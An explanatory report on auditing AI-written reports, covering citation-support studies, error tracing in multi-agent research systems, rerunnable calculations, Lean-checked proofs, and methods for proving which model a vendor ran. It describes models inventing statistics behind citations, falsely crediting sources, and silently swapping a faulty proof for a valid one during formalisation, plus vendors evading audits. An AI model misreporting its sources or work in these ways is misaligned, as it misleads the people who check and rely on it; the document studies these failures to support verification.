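Two design choices probably make the models look worse than they are. For the topic test, the judge saw only the first 5,000 characters (roughly 800 words) of each page. The paper doesn't state whether the same cut applied to the support test. If it did, a claim taken from page 30 of a long document would have failed even if correct.

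The program also counted a link at the end of a passage as the citation for every earlier sentence in the passage that had no link of its own. Writers often intend this, but a passage may also open with a general remark that the source was never meant to cover. Models differ in how often they cite, so this rule could also account for some of the differences between them.

The sample may be smaller than it appears. Success rates such as 83.3% and 16.7% can't come from 130 queries, but they fit 30 or a multiple of 30. The paper also doesn't give the number of citations at each search depth. GPT-5.4's 78.6% at two calls could be 11 supported claims out of 14, though larger samples also fit. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the gap between how often citations are on topic and how often they support the claim, which is wide for nearly every model.

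Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, found a similar gap with a different method. They collected reports on 100 queries from four commercial systems and had an AI judge sort each pair of claim and source into full, partial or no support, after tuning the judge against three human experts. The sources fully supported between 55% and 71% of claims. The paper also gives an average score, counting full support as 1, partial as 0 and none as −1, from which one can work out the other two shares:

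| System | Full support | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 56% | 30% | 14% |
| Gemini | 55% | 36% | 9% |

OpenAI's system had the largest share of fully supported claims and also the largest share with no support. Gemini's had the smallest share of both. A yes-or-no score has no category for partly supported claims, which matters because a reviewer might repair such a claim by weakening its wording. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, so Qwen's good result needs independent confirmation.

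### Which part of the system made the mistake

Deep research systems often divide the work among several agents. In AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, searchers extract and summarise passages, researchers write notes from this material, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. A claim can lose its source or gain a false number at any handover.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced faulty sentences back through AI-Q and two similar systems on 20 queries. They started with the agent that wrote the final report and compared each sentence only with what that agent had received. An AI judge checked whether this material supported the sentence, whether the supporting parts had citations, and whether the agent passed those citations on. If all three held, the fault had to lie further back, so they repeated the test on the agent that had supplied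 the material.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports started with the orchestrator and 14.8% with the researchers. About 31% of the errors were hallucinations, meaning that nothing the agent had received fully supported the sentence. The rest were citation mistakes, in which the agent had the evidence but relied on an uncited part of it, left out the citation or gave an incomplete one. So a claim may be true even if its citation fails, and its real source may be in the run record.

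The orchestrator's large share is surprising, because Hirsch and colleagues found mistakes in 30.9% of the orchestrator's sampled sentences and 70.8% of the researchers'. The tracing method may explain part of this, since it stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method attributes the error entirely to the orchestrator. The judge also makes mistakes, and matched the verdict of human annotators on 76% of 50 sentences.

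One of the other systems, TrajectoryKit, runs on a small open model. Its cited sources supported only 7.1% of its claims, and it repeatedly attached precise, invented statistics to sources that didn't contain them. On a standard measure of report quality, its reports still scored about as well as those of the third system, MS-Agent, whose cited sources supported 28.5% of its claims.

The passages that searchers copied from a single document were the most reliable material in AI-Q. Only 3.8% of them had a problem, which was always missing context. When the researchers gave the orchestrator these passages instead of the notes, the share of supported claims rose from 64.5% to 69.7% over 50 queries. The standard errors were about four points, so some of that gain could be chance.

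An auditor can trace an error in this way only if the system logged what each agent received.

### Whether the model used the source

A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its weights and then cite any retrieved document that agrees. The answer and citation look the same as they would if the model had taken the answer from the document.

Wallat and colleagues tested for this in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. They took short phrases that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and pasted each one into a different document without any context. Then they asked the question again. The model cited the new document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document was random, 57% when the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

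The paper's summary reports that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, which overstates the result. The 57% refers to documents that the researchers had altered to invite a citation, so it doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. The test also covered only one model, now over two years old, and only phrases of a few words.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave it simple questions, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied parts of its internal activity from one run into the other and measured whether it became more or less likely to cite. The decision depended heavily on whether a name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer had less influence. Larger models may work differently, but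 in this one a citation says little about where the answer came from.

Asking the model whether it used a source isn't reliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) compared a model's statements about a passage with whether the passage had influenced its answer. The model credited the passage in 98% of cases where it had mattered and in 65% of cases where it hadn't. Special training cut the rate of false credits to between 21% and 38%, but also lowered the rate of correct credits to between 86% and 92%.

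For a plain fact, whether a source supports the claim usually matters more than whether the model used that source, since a figure that matches the saved ledger misleads nobody, wherever the model got it. Whether the model used the source matters more when someone has to find the cause of an error. For example, if the bank discovers that an old draft contained false figures, it needs to know which reports drew on that draft. The citations can't establish this, but the run records narrow the search by showing which reports had the draft in their input.

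### Saving the source as it stood

All four tests need the source as the model received it, so they depend on the copies of retrieved documents in the run record. Onweller and colleagues fetched pages after the models had finished their reports, so a correct citation could have failed because the page had since changed. Hirsch and colleagues instead used the copies in each system's own log, which also avoided paywalls and the risk that two programs would extract different text from the same page.

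A public archive is a poor substitute for the organisation's own copy, because it may have no copy or one from another month. A useful snapshot contains:

- the original page or file, with its address and the time of retrieval
- the text that the software extracted from it and gave to the model
- a hash of each
- the start and end of the passage behind each claim

The original document and the extracted text are both necessary because extraction can drop a footnote or scramble a table. With only the extracted text, a reviewer couldn't tell whether an error was in the document or came from the extraction.

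A reader can refute a citation if it identifies the exact passage it relies on. Someone who finds no support in a 200-page document may have missed it, but she can decide within minutes whether three cited lines support the claim. A passage can still mislead when read alone, for example if it contains a figure that the document lists under the heading "Provisional". The bank should therefore save the whole document and mark the passage in it.

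Langham (2026) describes a law firm that, after filing a brief with AI errors, began to require a PDF of the court opinion behind every quotation or parenthetical citation. Such a rule should also cover paraphrases in the running text, since that is where errors remained in *Leiske*.

### The source for "mainly in commercial property"

In the bank's saved query result, overdue loans rise from 62 to 76 million in total, and from 21 to 30 million in commercial property. Exactly where the link leads still determines what an inspector can conclude about the claim "mainly in commercial property".

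| The link leads to | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|
| The live ledger | Today's figures, which may differ from October's |
| The saved result as a whole | The right figures, but no indication of which ones the claim rests on |
| The third-quarter figures only | 30 of 76 million, or 39%, so the claim looks false |
| The figures for both quarters | A rise of 9 out of 14 million, or 64%, so the claim holds for the increase |

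The live ledger could mislead her even if nobody corrected an error in it. Suppose hotel loans accounted for 4 of the 9 million, and the bank later moves them from commercial property to a new category, leisure. The ledger would then show commercial property contributing 5 of the 14 million, or 36%, and a claim that was true in October would look false. The bank therefore has to save its definition of commercial property, as it does for "overdue".

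Editing a sentence can also change whether its source supports it. With the model's original phrase, "driven by weakness in commercial property", the link would have passed the existence and topic tests but failed the support test. The analyst's edit happened to fix that, but another edit could just as easily break the link. If a manager changed the phrase to "mainly in office buildings", the link would still be there, but the query result has no separate figure for offices. Software can catch such edits by storing a hash of the sentence with each link and flagging the link for a new check whenever the sentence no longer matches.

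## Calculations and proofs that anyone can rerun

A citation saves the inspector a search, but she still has to read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim. For some claims, a program can do the checking. If the bank hands over its saved ledger extract and the program that computed 3.8%, the inspector can run the program herself and see whether she gets the same figure. This check works the same way whether a model, an analyst or a consultant wrote the program.

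### Figures computed from stored data

A language model can generate "3.8%" as text, or it can generate a short program that calculates the figure. If it generates a program, other software runs it on stored data and inserts the result into the sentence, so the figure doesn't depend on the model copying it correctly. For the bank's sentence, the program divides 62 and 76 million by 2,000 million to get the two percentages, and 9 million by 14 million to test "mainly in commercial property". Someone must first define "mainly" for that test. Here it means more than half of the increase, so 64% passes. The bank should save that rule with the program.

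To rerun the calculation, the inspector needs the data as they stood in October, the program and the rounding rule. If overdue loans had been 77 million, the share would have been 3.85%, which some software rounds to 3.9% and some to 3.8%.

A rerun catches slips in arithmetic and copying. It doesn't catch a program that faithfully computes the wrong thing. In these invented variants, the first mistake is a wrong definition and the second is a wrong table:

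| What the program does | Third-quarter result | Result of a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Counts loans over 90 days late, as the policy requires | 76 ÷ 2,000 = 3.8% | 3.8% |
| Counts loans over 30 days late | 104 ÷ 2,000 = 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Divides by the table of approved credit limits instead of the table of outstanding loans | 76 ÷ 2,500 = 3.0% | 3.0% |

To find these mistakes, the inspector can compare the program with the credit policy, or a second analyst can write her own program from the policy without seeing the first. If the two programs give different results, at least one is wrong. If the policy is ambiguous, both analysts may misread it in the same way. Neither method detects errors in the ledger itself.

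### A mark for figures that match their source

A model may write a different figure even when the right one is in its input. In an example from *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025), the World Bank put the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 5.7%, but a model might report it as 6%. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, proposes moving the checking of figures into the software that displays the answer.

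The data source supplies each value with an identifier, and the model has to put that identifier in a tag around the number. The display software looks up the stored value, then marks the number as verified if the two match and flags it if they don't. Untagged numbers get no mark. The model can't fake the mark by typing a tick, because the software ignores such symbols in the text.

Whoever sets up the system decides what counts as a match. The strictest rule requires exact equality, so the software flags 5.69% when the stored value is 5.69201612823412. Other rules allow rounding, a change of scale such as "K" for thousands, or a small deviation if the sentence says "about".

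A loose comparison rule can let errors through. If the system allows rounding to whole numbers, it rounds both numbers before comparing them. It would then verify 6% for Philippine growth, which the paper opens with as an error, and it would also verify 6.4%. At the bank, 3.6% would pass for 3.8%, since both round to 4%.

Solatorio proves that the software never marks a number as verified without a matching stored value. This follows almost directly from the design, and it doesn't cover the words around the number. If the model wrote that overdue loans stood at 3.1% in the third quarter but tagged a second-quarter value of 3.1%, the software would still mark the figure as verified. A reader would notice the error only by opening the details behind the mark.

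The paper leaves ratios and totals to future work, so the bank could use the method for 3.8% only if its database already stored that percentage. The paper also reports no measurements of how reliably models tag their numbers.

### Fixed rules for clinical tables

Drug companies already have a second programmer independently recreate the tables for a clinical trial, and reviewers read the results, but errors still get through. The US Food and Drug Administration's website carries corrections to briefing documents for meetings on cancer drugs, some for faulty arithmetic or denominators. Lu, Zheng and Han (2026), who all work for drug companies, describe PROVE, a system that looks for such errors, in *Bridging Probabilistic LLMs and Deterministic Statistical Validation*.

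PROVE leaves every numerical and logical verdict on its built-in checks to ordinary programs with fixed rules. Some rules concern a single table:

- A percentage must equal the count divided by the size of the group.
- The categories must add up to the total.
- A confidence interval and a p-value must be possible and consistent.
- The patients with one kind of side effect can't outnumber those with any side effect.

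Others compare tables with each other, with the patient listings behind them or with an earlier version of the report.

The language model identifies what the tables describe. One table may have a row called "any adverse event" and another "participants with at least one side effect", and the program has to match the two. The model can also look up passages in the trial's analysis plan and suggest points for a person to review. A study team can switch the model off.

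Suppose a table gives "18 (34%)" for a group of 50 patients. PROVE reports the rule it applied, the observed 34%, the expected 36%, and the row and column. Where it can, it adds supporting evidence, such as the patient listing. The reviewer can confirm the finding by dividing 18 by 50, without trusting the model or the program.

Lu and colleagues tested PROVE on ten synthetic lung cancer trials. For each they made one clean set of tables and one with 15 planted errors. When the tables used the labels that the rules expected, every version of PROVE scored perfectly. They then reworded some of the labels:

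| How the system recognised labels | Planted errors found | Reported errors that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 52.7% | 98.6% |
| Similar spelling | 58.8% | 98.8% |
| Similar meaning, scored by a small model | 52.7% | 98.6% |
| Large language model | 99.3% | 100% |
| None (people reviewed the tables) | 46.7% | 52.6% |

All four automated versions ran the same numerical checks, so the gain came entirely from recognising labels. When the system matched labels by exact wording, it missed almost half of the errors, most likely because it never connected the reworded rows to the right rules. A report with no findings therefore means little without a list of the checks that ran.

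The planted errors came only from classes of error that the rules cover, so 99.3% isn't an estimate for errors in real reports. The comparison with people is also weak, because seven biostatisticians each reviewed one set of tables for 15 minutes to an hour, far less than a full independent recreation. If a dataset wrongly leaves out ten patients everywhere, all the tables may agree with each other and pass.

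### Proofs that a small program can check

In mathematics, a program can check the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. The kernel rejects invalid steps no matter how unreliable the author is. An auditor should also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

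The bank's percentage would look like this:

> theorem overdue_share : (76 : ℚ) / 2000 = 38 / 1000 := by norm_num

The text between the first colon and ":=" is the statement, and "norm_num" is the command to prove it by routine arithmetic. Lean can prove that 76 ÷ 2,000 is 3.8%, but not that the bank had 76 million in overdue loans.

The largest test of this approach so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a complete Lean proof and only ten come with the prompts used. The missing prompts hardly matter for a result with a Lean proof, but mathematicians have to read the manuscripts to check the rest.

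The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found them, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts for the three withdrawals.

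Confirming a proof takes longer than rejecting it, since one wrong sign can invalidate it but accepting it means checking all of it. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results OpenAI released to be correct or fixable, Infobae reported in late November. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the majority without Lean proofs. His forecast is informed but does not verify the results, and the panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed them either, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

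### A valid proof of something else

A Lean proof establishes the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one its author intended. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

A mismatch between a formal statement and its intended meaning can be hard to see. Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, which simplifies many proofs. Suppose the bank wants to prove that the overdue share is below 5% in every loan category, and one category has 20 million overdue but a total of zero because of a data error. Lean computes that category's share as 0% and accepts the proof. The statement is true under Lean's definition of division but isn't what the bank meant. An assumption that can never hold causes a similar problem, because any statement can be proved from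 it.

Someone who understands the subject has to read the formal statement and the definitions behind it. This is usually much less work than reading the proof, and that saving is the main practical benefit of formal proof for a reviewer. A new result with dozens of new definitions leaves more room for mistakes than a famous problem with a short statement that many people can check.

The written proof can also differ from the formal one, so a valid formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a faulty proof that factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used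 the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead, and Lean accepted the proof.

They found similar differences between the paper and the Lean proof for OpenAI's best-known result, a September proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. One step in the paper bounds a function using four more derivatives than appear in the result. The closest Lean theorem needs five more, so it is weaker. In another step, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

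An AI system that translates a paper's proof into Lean typically revises its code until the code passes. Any valid proof of the statement will pass, so the system may repair or replace a faulty argument and leave the error in the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The mismatch matters little to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. But a mathematician who uses the four-derivative bound from the paper would be relying on a bound that Lean never checked.

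Lean also doesn't check a paper's claims about its own importance. In August, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, announced in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI said there had been no progress on the problems for at least a decade, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

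OpenAI has published the work behind one of its later claims but not another. In October it published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The disproof came with a Lean version, and three outside computer scientists are to lead the review, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*. The same month OpenAI claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. It has kept all 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists examines them, so nobody else can check the proof until OpenAI publishes it.

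Formal proofs are taking less work to produce, but the amount still depends on the problem. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 formalising and verifying it.

### What an ordinary report can offer

Few workplace documents need Lean, since a saved query and a few lines of code are enough to check most figures. Much of the text can't be checked by rerunning a calculation or proof, because it concerns causes, events or judgments that can't be determined from the stored data.

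| Part of a report | What a program can check | What a person still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| "Overdue loans rose from 3.1% to 3.8%" | Both percentages | Whether the program uses the right definition and table |
| "Mainly in commercial property" | Whether the sector accounts for over half of the increase | Whether readers will understand "mainly" that way |
| Totals that appear in several tables | Whether they agree | Whether the underlying data are complete |
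| A quotation | Whether the words are in the source | Whether they support the claim |
| A forecast of next year's losses | Whether the same model and data give the same forecast | Whether the assumptions are reasonable |
| "Driven by weakness in commercial property" | Where loans became overdue | Why they did |
| "He admitted taking the phone" | Whether those words are in the transcript | What the man said and meant |

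A report can also pass all these checks and still mislead by omission. Suppose the bank sold 30 million of overdue loans in September, just before the quarter ended. Without the sale, overdue loans would have been 106 million out of 2,030 million, or 5.2%. The 3.8% is correct, and a program that checks only the sentences in the report won't detect that the sale is missing.

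## Running the model again and proving which model ran

An inspector who reruns the bank's program for the overdue share gets 3.8% every time. But if she tests the rest of the paragraph with a replay, by giving the recorded input to the same model, she often gets different words, even when the record is complete and unaltered.

### Why the same prompt gives different text

To choose each token (a word or part of a word), the model scores every candidate. Software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to draw a candidate at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the software takes the candidate with the highest score. At higher temperatures the draw is still repeatable in principle, because computers usually derive their random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and anyone who has the seed can reproduce them.

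A saved seed or a temperature of zero should therefore be enough for an exact replay. But the scores themselves can change slightly between runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

> (1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000  
> 1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

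In the first line, rounding removes each 4 in turn. In the second, the 4s are added together first, and their sum is large enough to round up. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs a vast number of additions for each token. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and all the later text then builds on a different token.

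In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that results vary mainly because the number of requests the server processes together changes. For speed, the software groups the additions differently for a small batch than for a large one. The bank's request may share the server with three others at night and forty at noon, so its scores depend on how busy the server is, even though no text passes between the requests. Many engineers had blamed the GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, because its many cores may finish their work in an unpredictable order. But the same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a GPU, gave exactly the same result each time.

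To measure the effect, the lab asked the open model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All the responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City", which is also correct because Queens is part of the city.

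The lab fixed this by rewriting the routines that add up many numbers, so that each request's additions happen in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 with the first version of the new routines. After the lab improved one of the routines, they took 42 seconds, about 1.6 times as long as with the standard software.

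### What serving software offers in 2026

Two widely used open-source programs for running models, SGLang and vLLM, now include a mode based on this remedy. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's mode within weeks of the lab's post.

The modes can make generation much slower. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the time per generated token on two models spread over several GPUs. SGLang's mode took 1.59 to 6.34 times as long as its standard settings, and vLLM's took 2.83 to 10.3 times as long. *CoRun* (2026) reports that such routines cut the number of tokens a server generates per second by up to 74%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed every other request in its batch and cut the server's output by 56%.

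All three papers propose a replacement for these modes, which gave the researchers a reason to look for cases where the modes perform badly. Xin and colleagues' system keeps the fast routines but stops the batch from influencing which routine the server uses. When tuned to each level of load, it took 4% to 17% longer than the standard settings. If others confirm this, the slowdown will no longer be much of an argument against repeatable output.

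A mode labelled "deterministic" may still fail to repeat a result. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested both programs, each with two versions of the routine that relates a text's tokens to one another. It compared the models' raw scores bit by bit while varying the batch, the way the server split up the prompt, and the reuse of earlier computation. It also compared scores from generating a text with scores from processing the same text all at once. Three of the four set-ups matched in every comparison with Llama 3.1-8B, but none did with Gemma 3-4B. When only the batch varied, between 193 and 256 of 296 comparisons matched.

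Different scores don't always lead to different words, so replays would succeed more often than these figures suggest. Xin and colleagues found that, with SGLang's standard settings, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems (2.5%). An organisation should test its own model on its own machines before promising replays. It also needs control of the server, so a bank using a commercial service can get repeatable output only if the vendor provides it.

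### What else has to stay the same

Xin and colleagues write a model's output as a function of everything that can affect it:

> y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B)

Here x is the full input, s the seed and M the model's code and weights. D is the deployment, including the exact build of the serving software, the type of GPU and the way several GPUs share the work. T stands for the choice of calculation routines, and B for whatever else the server is doing at the time. Repeatable serving removes the influence of B. Everything else has to be the same in the replay as in the original run:

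| What must match | How a replay can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model version | The product name now refers to a newer model |
| Hidden instructions | The software inserts today's date |
| Retrieved documents | A new search finds the revised credit policy |
| Tool results | The ledger query returns corrected figures |
| Settings and seed | Nobody saved the seed |
| Software and chips | An update changes the order of additions |

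The inspector should therefore give the model the saved documents and tool results instead of letting it fetch them again. If the system called the model several times, she should replay each call on its own recorded input. Otherwise, one different word in the first call's output could change the input to all the later ones. She may still lack part of the input, because a commercial vendor can add instructions that the bank never sees and can't record.

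### When the vendor retires the model

Vendors retire old model versions, and an inspection may come years after the run. Once a version is gone, even a perfect record of the run isn't enough to replay it. A newer version may produce the same output from the same input or a different one, but neither result shows what the old model would have done.

A bank that expects to need replays can use an open model and archive it. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which is cheap to store. Thinking Machines Lab warns that even a repeatable calculation may give a different result on other hardware or software, so the bank also has to keep the serving software and have access to the same type of GPU, although old chips are harder to keep working than old files.

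With a closed model, the bank could ask the vendor to keep the weights for as long as the bank keeps its records and to run replays on request. The inspector would then have to trust the vendor's statement of which model it ran. The vendor may have a stake in the answer, particularly if the dispute is about whether its model made the mistake.

### Checking a run by its internal values

Even during the original run, the bank had to trust the vendor about which model it was using. A vendor can save money by serving a smaller model or by storing the weights with fewer digits (quantisation), and it can also make mistakes. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that when some companies served the open model Kimi K2, its tool calls were only 61% to 72% similar to those of a reference version. They also describe a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being chosen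 and went unnoticed for weeks.

One way to check is to run the model again and compare its internal values, allowing for rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) does this with a small fingerprint. For every 32 tokens, the vendor takes the 128 largest values from the model's last layer, which rounding affects least, and packs them with their positions into 258 bytes. The auditor later gives the prompt and the finished answer to her own copy of the model, computes the same values and counts the mismatches. Because she already has the text, she can process all the tokens at once. In *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that used TOPLOC to check work done on outsiders' computers, this was up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

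Ong and colleagues report no errors in their tests of TOPLOC. They compared each value's exponent, roughly its order of magnitude. In honest runs on different chips and software, at most 28 of 128 exponents differed. When the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, at least 67 differed, so a cut-off of 38 separated the two groups. But they chose the cut-off after looking at errors in the honest runs, so the lack of false alarms is unsurprising. They also found only a small margin between 16-bit and 8-bit versions of a model. *TensorCommitments* (2026), which proposes a successor, reports that TOPLOC misses changes that leave the last layer almost intact. The new method's detection rate was 12% higher than TOPLOC's when someone added noise to the model and 48% higher when someone forged the prompt.

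Karvonen and colleagues point out a more serious weakness of a fingerprint as evidence about a document. It shows that the model's values fit the text, but not that the model generated it. A dishonest vendor could write "overdue loans rose to 3.6%" by hand, run the sentence through the right model and record a valid fingerprint.

Their Token-DiFR method closes most of this gap by checking the choice of each token. It requires the original seed. The auditor again processes the finished text in one pass, but for each position she also recreates the random numbers and computes

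> z = score + temperature × seeded random number

for every candidate. The candidate with the highest z is the one the model should have chosen. If the record has a different token, the gap between the two values shows how far the record departs from the expected choice. Suppose that after "to 3." her run gives the digit 8 a value of 21.4 and the digit 6 a value of 15.1, but the saved draft has a 6. Rounding is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.3, so she would suspect an edit, a different model or a different input.

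In honest runs, over 98% of tokens matched exactly. To detect subtle changes, the auditor has to average the gaps over many tokens. At a 1% false alarm rate, the method separated a model quantised to 4 bits from honest runs almost perfectly with 300 tokens, but it needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect a milder change, in which the server stores only its working memory with fewer digits. With one of the three models, it couldn't reliably detect a slightly raised temperature when the honest runs came from different types of GPU. A second method, Activation-DiFR, uses fingerprints like TOPLOC's. It detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens, but it can't check how the software chose the tokens.

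A short report may therefore contain too little text to reveal a slightly degraded model, though a large gap at one figure would still show the inspector where to look. Token-DiFR suits later checks because it needs only the input, output, settings and seed from the original run. The vendor shouldn't pick the seed, however, because it could try different seeds until it got an answer it liked.

All these methods require the weights, so outsiders can't use them on closed models. An outsider can instead ask the service many short questions and check whether it gives each answer about as often as a trusted copy does, as in *One Token Is Enough* (2026). But this tests the model the vendor is serving today, which may not be the one that wrote last October's report.

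### Signed statements from secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret signing key. The chip, or software it has already checked, hashes the serving software and the model when the vendor loads them. The chip then signs an attestation containing these hashes and, if the software adds them, hashes of the input and output. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's public key and compares the program's hash with that of the version the vendor claims to have used.

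Checking a statement signed by the chip requires neither a second run nor access to the weights, which makes this method attractive for closed models. Unlike TOPLOC, it has no statistical error rate, because a signature is either valid or not. But *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) notes that the guarantee depends on trusting the hardware. The auditor has to believe that the manufacturer protected its keys and that the vendor, who may have the machine in its own building, hasn't broken into the protected area. Someone who extracts a chip's key can sign false statements that look genuine.

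An attestation that covers only the serving software doesn't identify the weights, and one without a hash of the output can't be tied to a particular report. If researchers find a flaw in the chip years later, every old attestation from that type of chip becomes doubtful. An outside timestamp helps because it can show that the bank had the attestation before anyone knew of the flaw.

### Proofs that hide the model

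A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was done correctly without revealing the secret data in it, such as a model's weights. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, divides the task by the layers of the model:

1. The vendor publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them.
2. It runs the model and commits to the values that pass from each layer to the next.
3. For each layer, it computes a proof that the output follows from the input and the committed weights.
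4. The auditor's software checks every proof, and checks that each layer starts with the values the previous one produced.

The proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 kilobytes, but they are slow to compute. Wang measured only small pieces of a model, and estimates that a full proof for the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes on a GPU.

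Proof systems for large models have advanced quickly. In 2025, Ong et al. and Karvonen et al. both dismissed such proofs as impractical, because proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model would have taken weeks at the speed of an earlier system. Solberg's system, Sable, proves 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. The proof is 135 megabytes, and an ordinary processor core checks it in 19 seconds.

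Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so he recommends them only for open models. He also describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that hides the weights and handles a model with 400 billion parameters. By default, each of its proofs covers a single token, and it doesn't check random sampling. An optional setting checks every token of a saved answer, but by a looser standard.

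A vendor can save work by proving only part of a run. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) divided a run of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 into 163 parts and proved five of them in 1,259 seconds. They always prove the two parts that connect to the prompt and the answer, and choose the other three at random. If exactly one of the remaining 161 parts is false, they have a 3/161, or 1.9%, chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 50% would take 37 independent audits of the same fault. The vendor also has to commit to the whole run before it learns which parts the auditor has chosen. Otherwise it can keep changing the false part until the selection misses it, which took 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on GPT-2.

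The error rate of a full proof is negligible by comparison. Solberg derives a bound of 2⁻¹⁰³ for Sable, so a wrong verdict is far more likely to come from a bug in the proving or checking software.

The larger problem for an ordinary report is that these systems prove what a modified model computed. To avoid rounding differences, Sable and the system by Lim and Yong both replace the model's decimals with whole numbers and fixed rounding rules. Sable's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a test text, and Lim and Yong's at about 85%. If the bank used the ordinary version in October, a later proof would show only what the modified version does with the same input, so the bank would have to use the modified version from the start. *IMMACULATE* (2026) instead has the vendor commit to its scores during the ordinary run and later prove, for selected requests,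 how far those scores were from the full-precision model's.

### Whom the auditor has to trust

| Evidence | Whom or what she trusts | Can she check it after the model's retirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation on her own machine | Whoever supplied her copy of the weights | Yes, if someone archived the weights |
| Recomputation by the vendor | The vendor | Only if the vendor kept the weights |
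| Hardware attestation | The chip's manufacturer and the chip's protection | Yes |
| Cryptographic proof | The mathematics and the checking software | Yes, without the weights |

In every case, somebody also has to connect the weights to a name because, as Lim and Yong note, a commitment identifies particular weights, "not a marketing name". If the vendor publishes the commitment for a cheaper model under the name of its best one, every proof will still pass. This substitution would be harder if an independent party tested the model and registered the commitment before the bank started using it.

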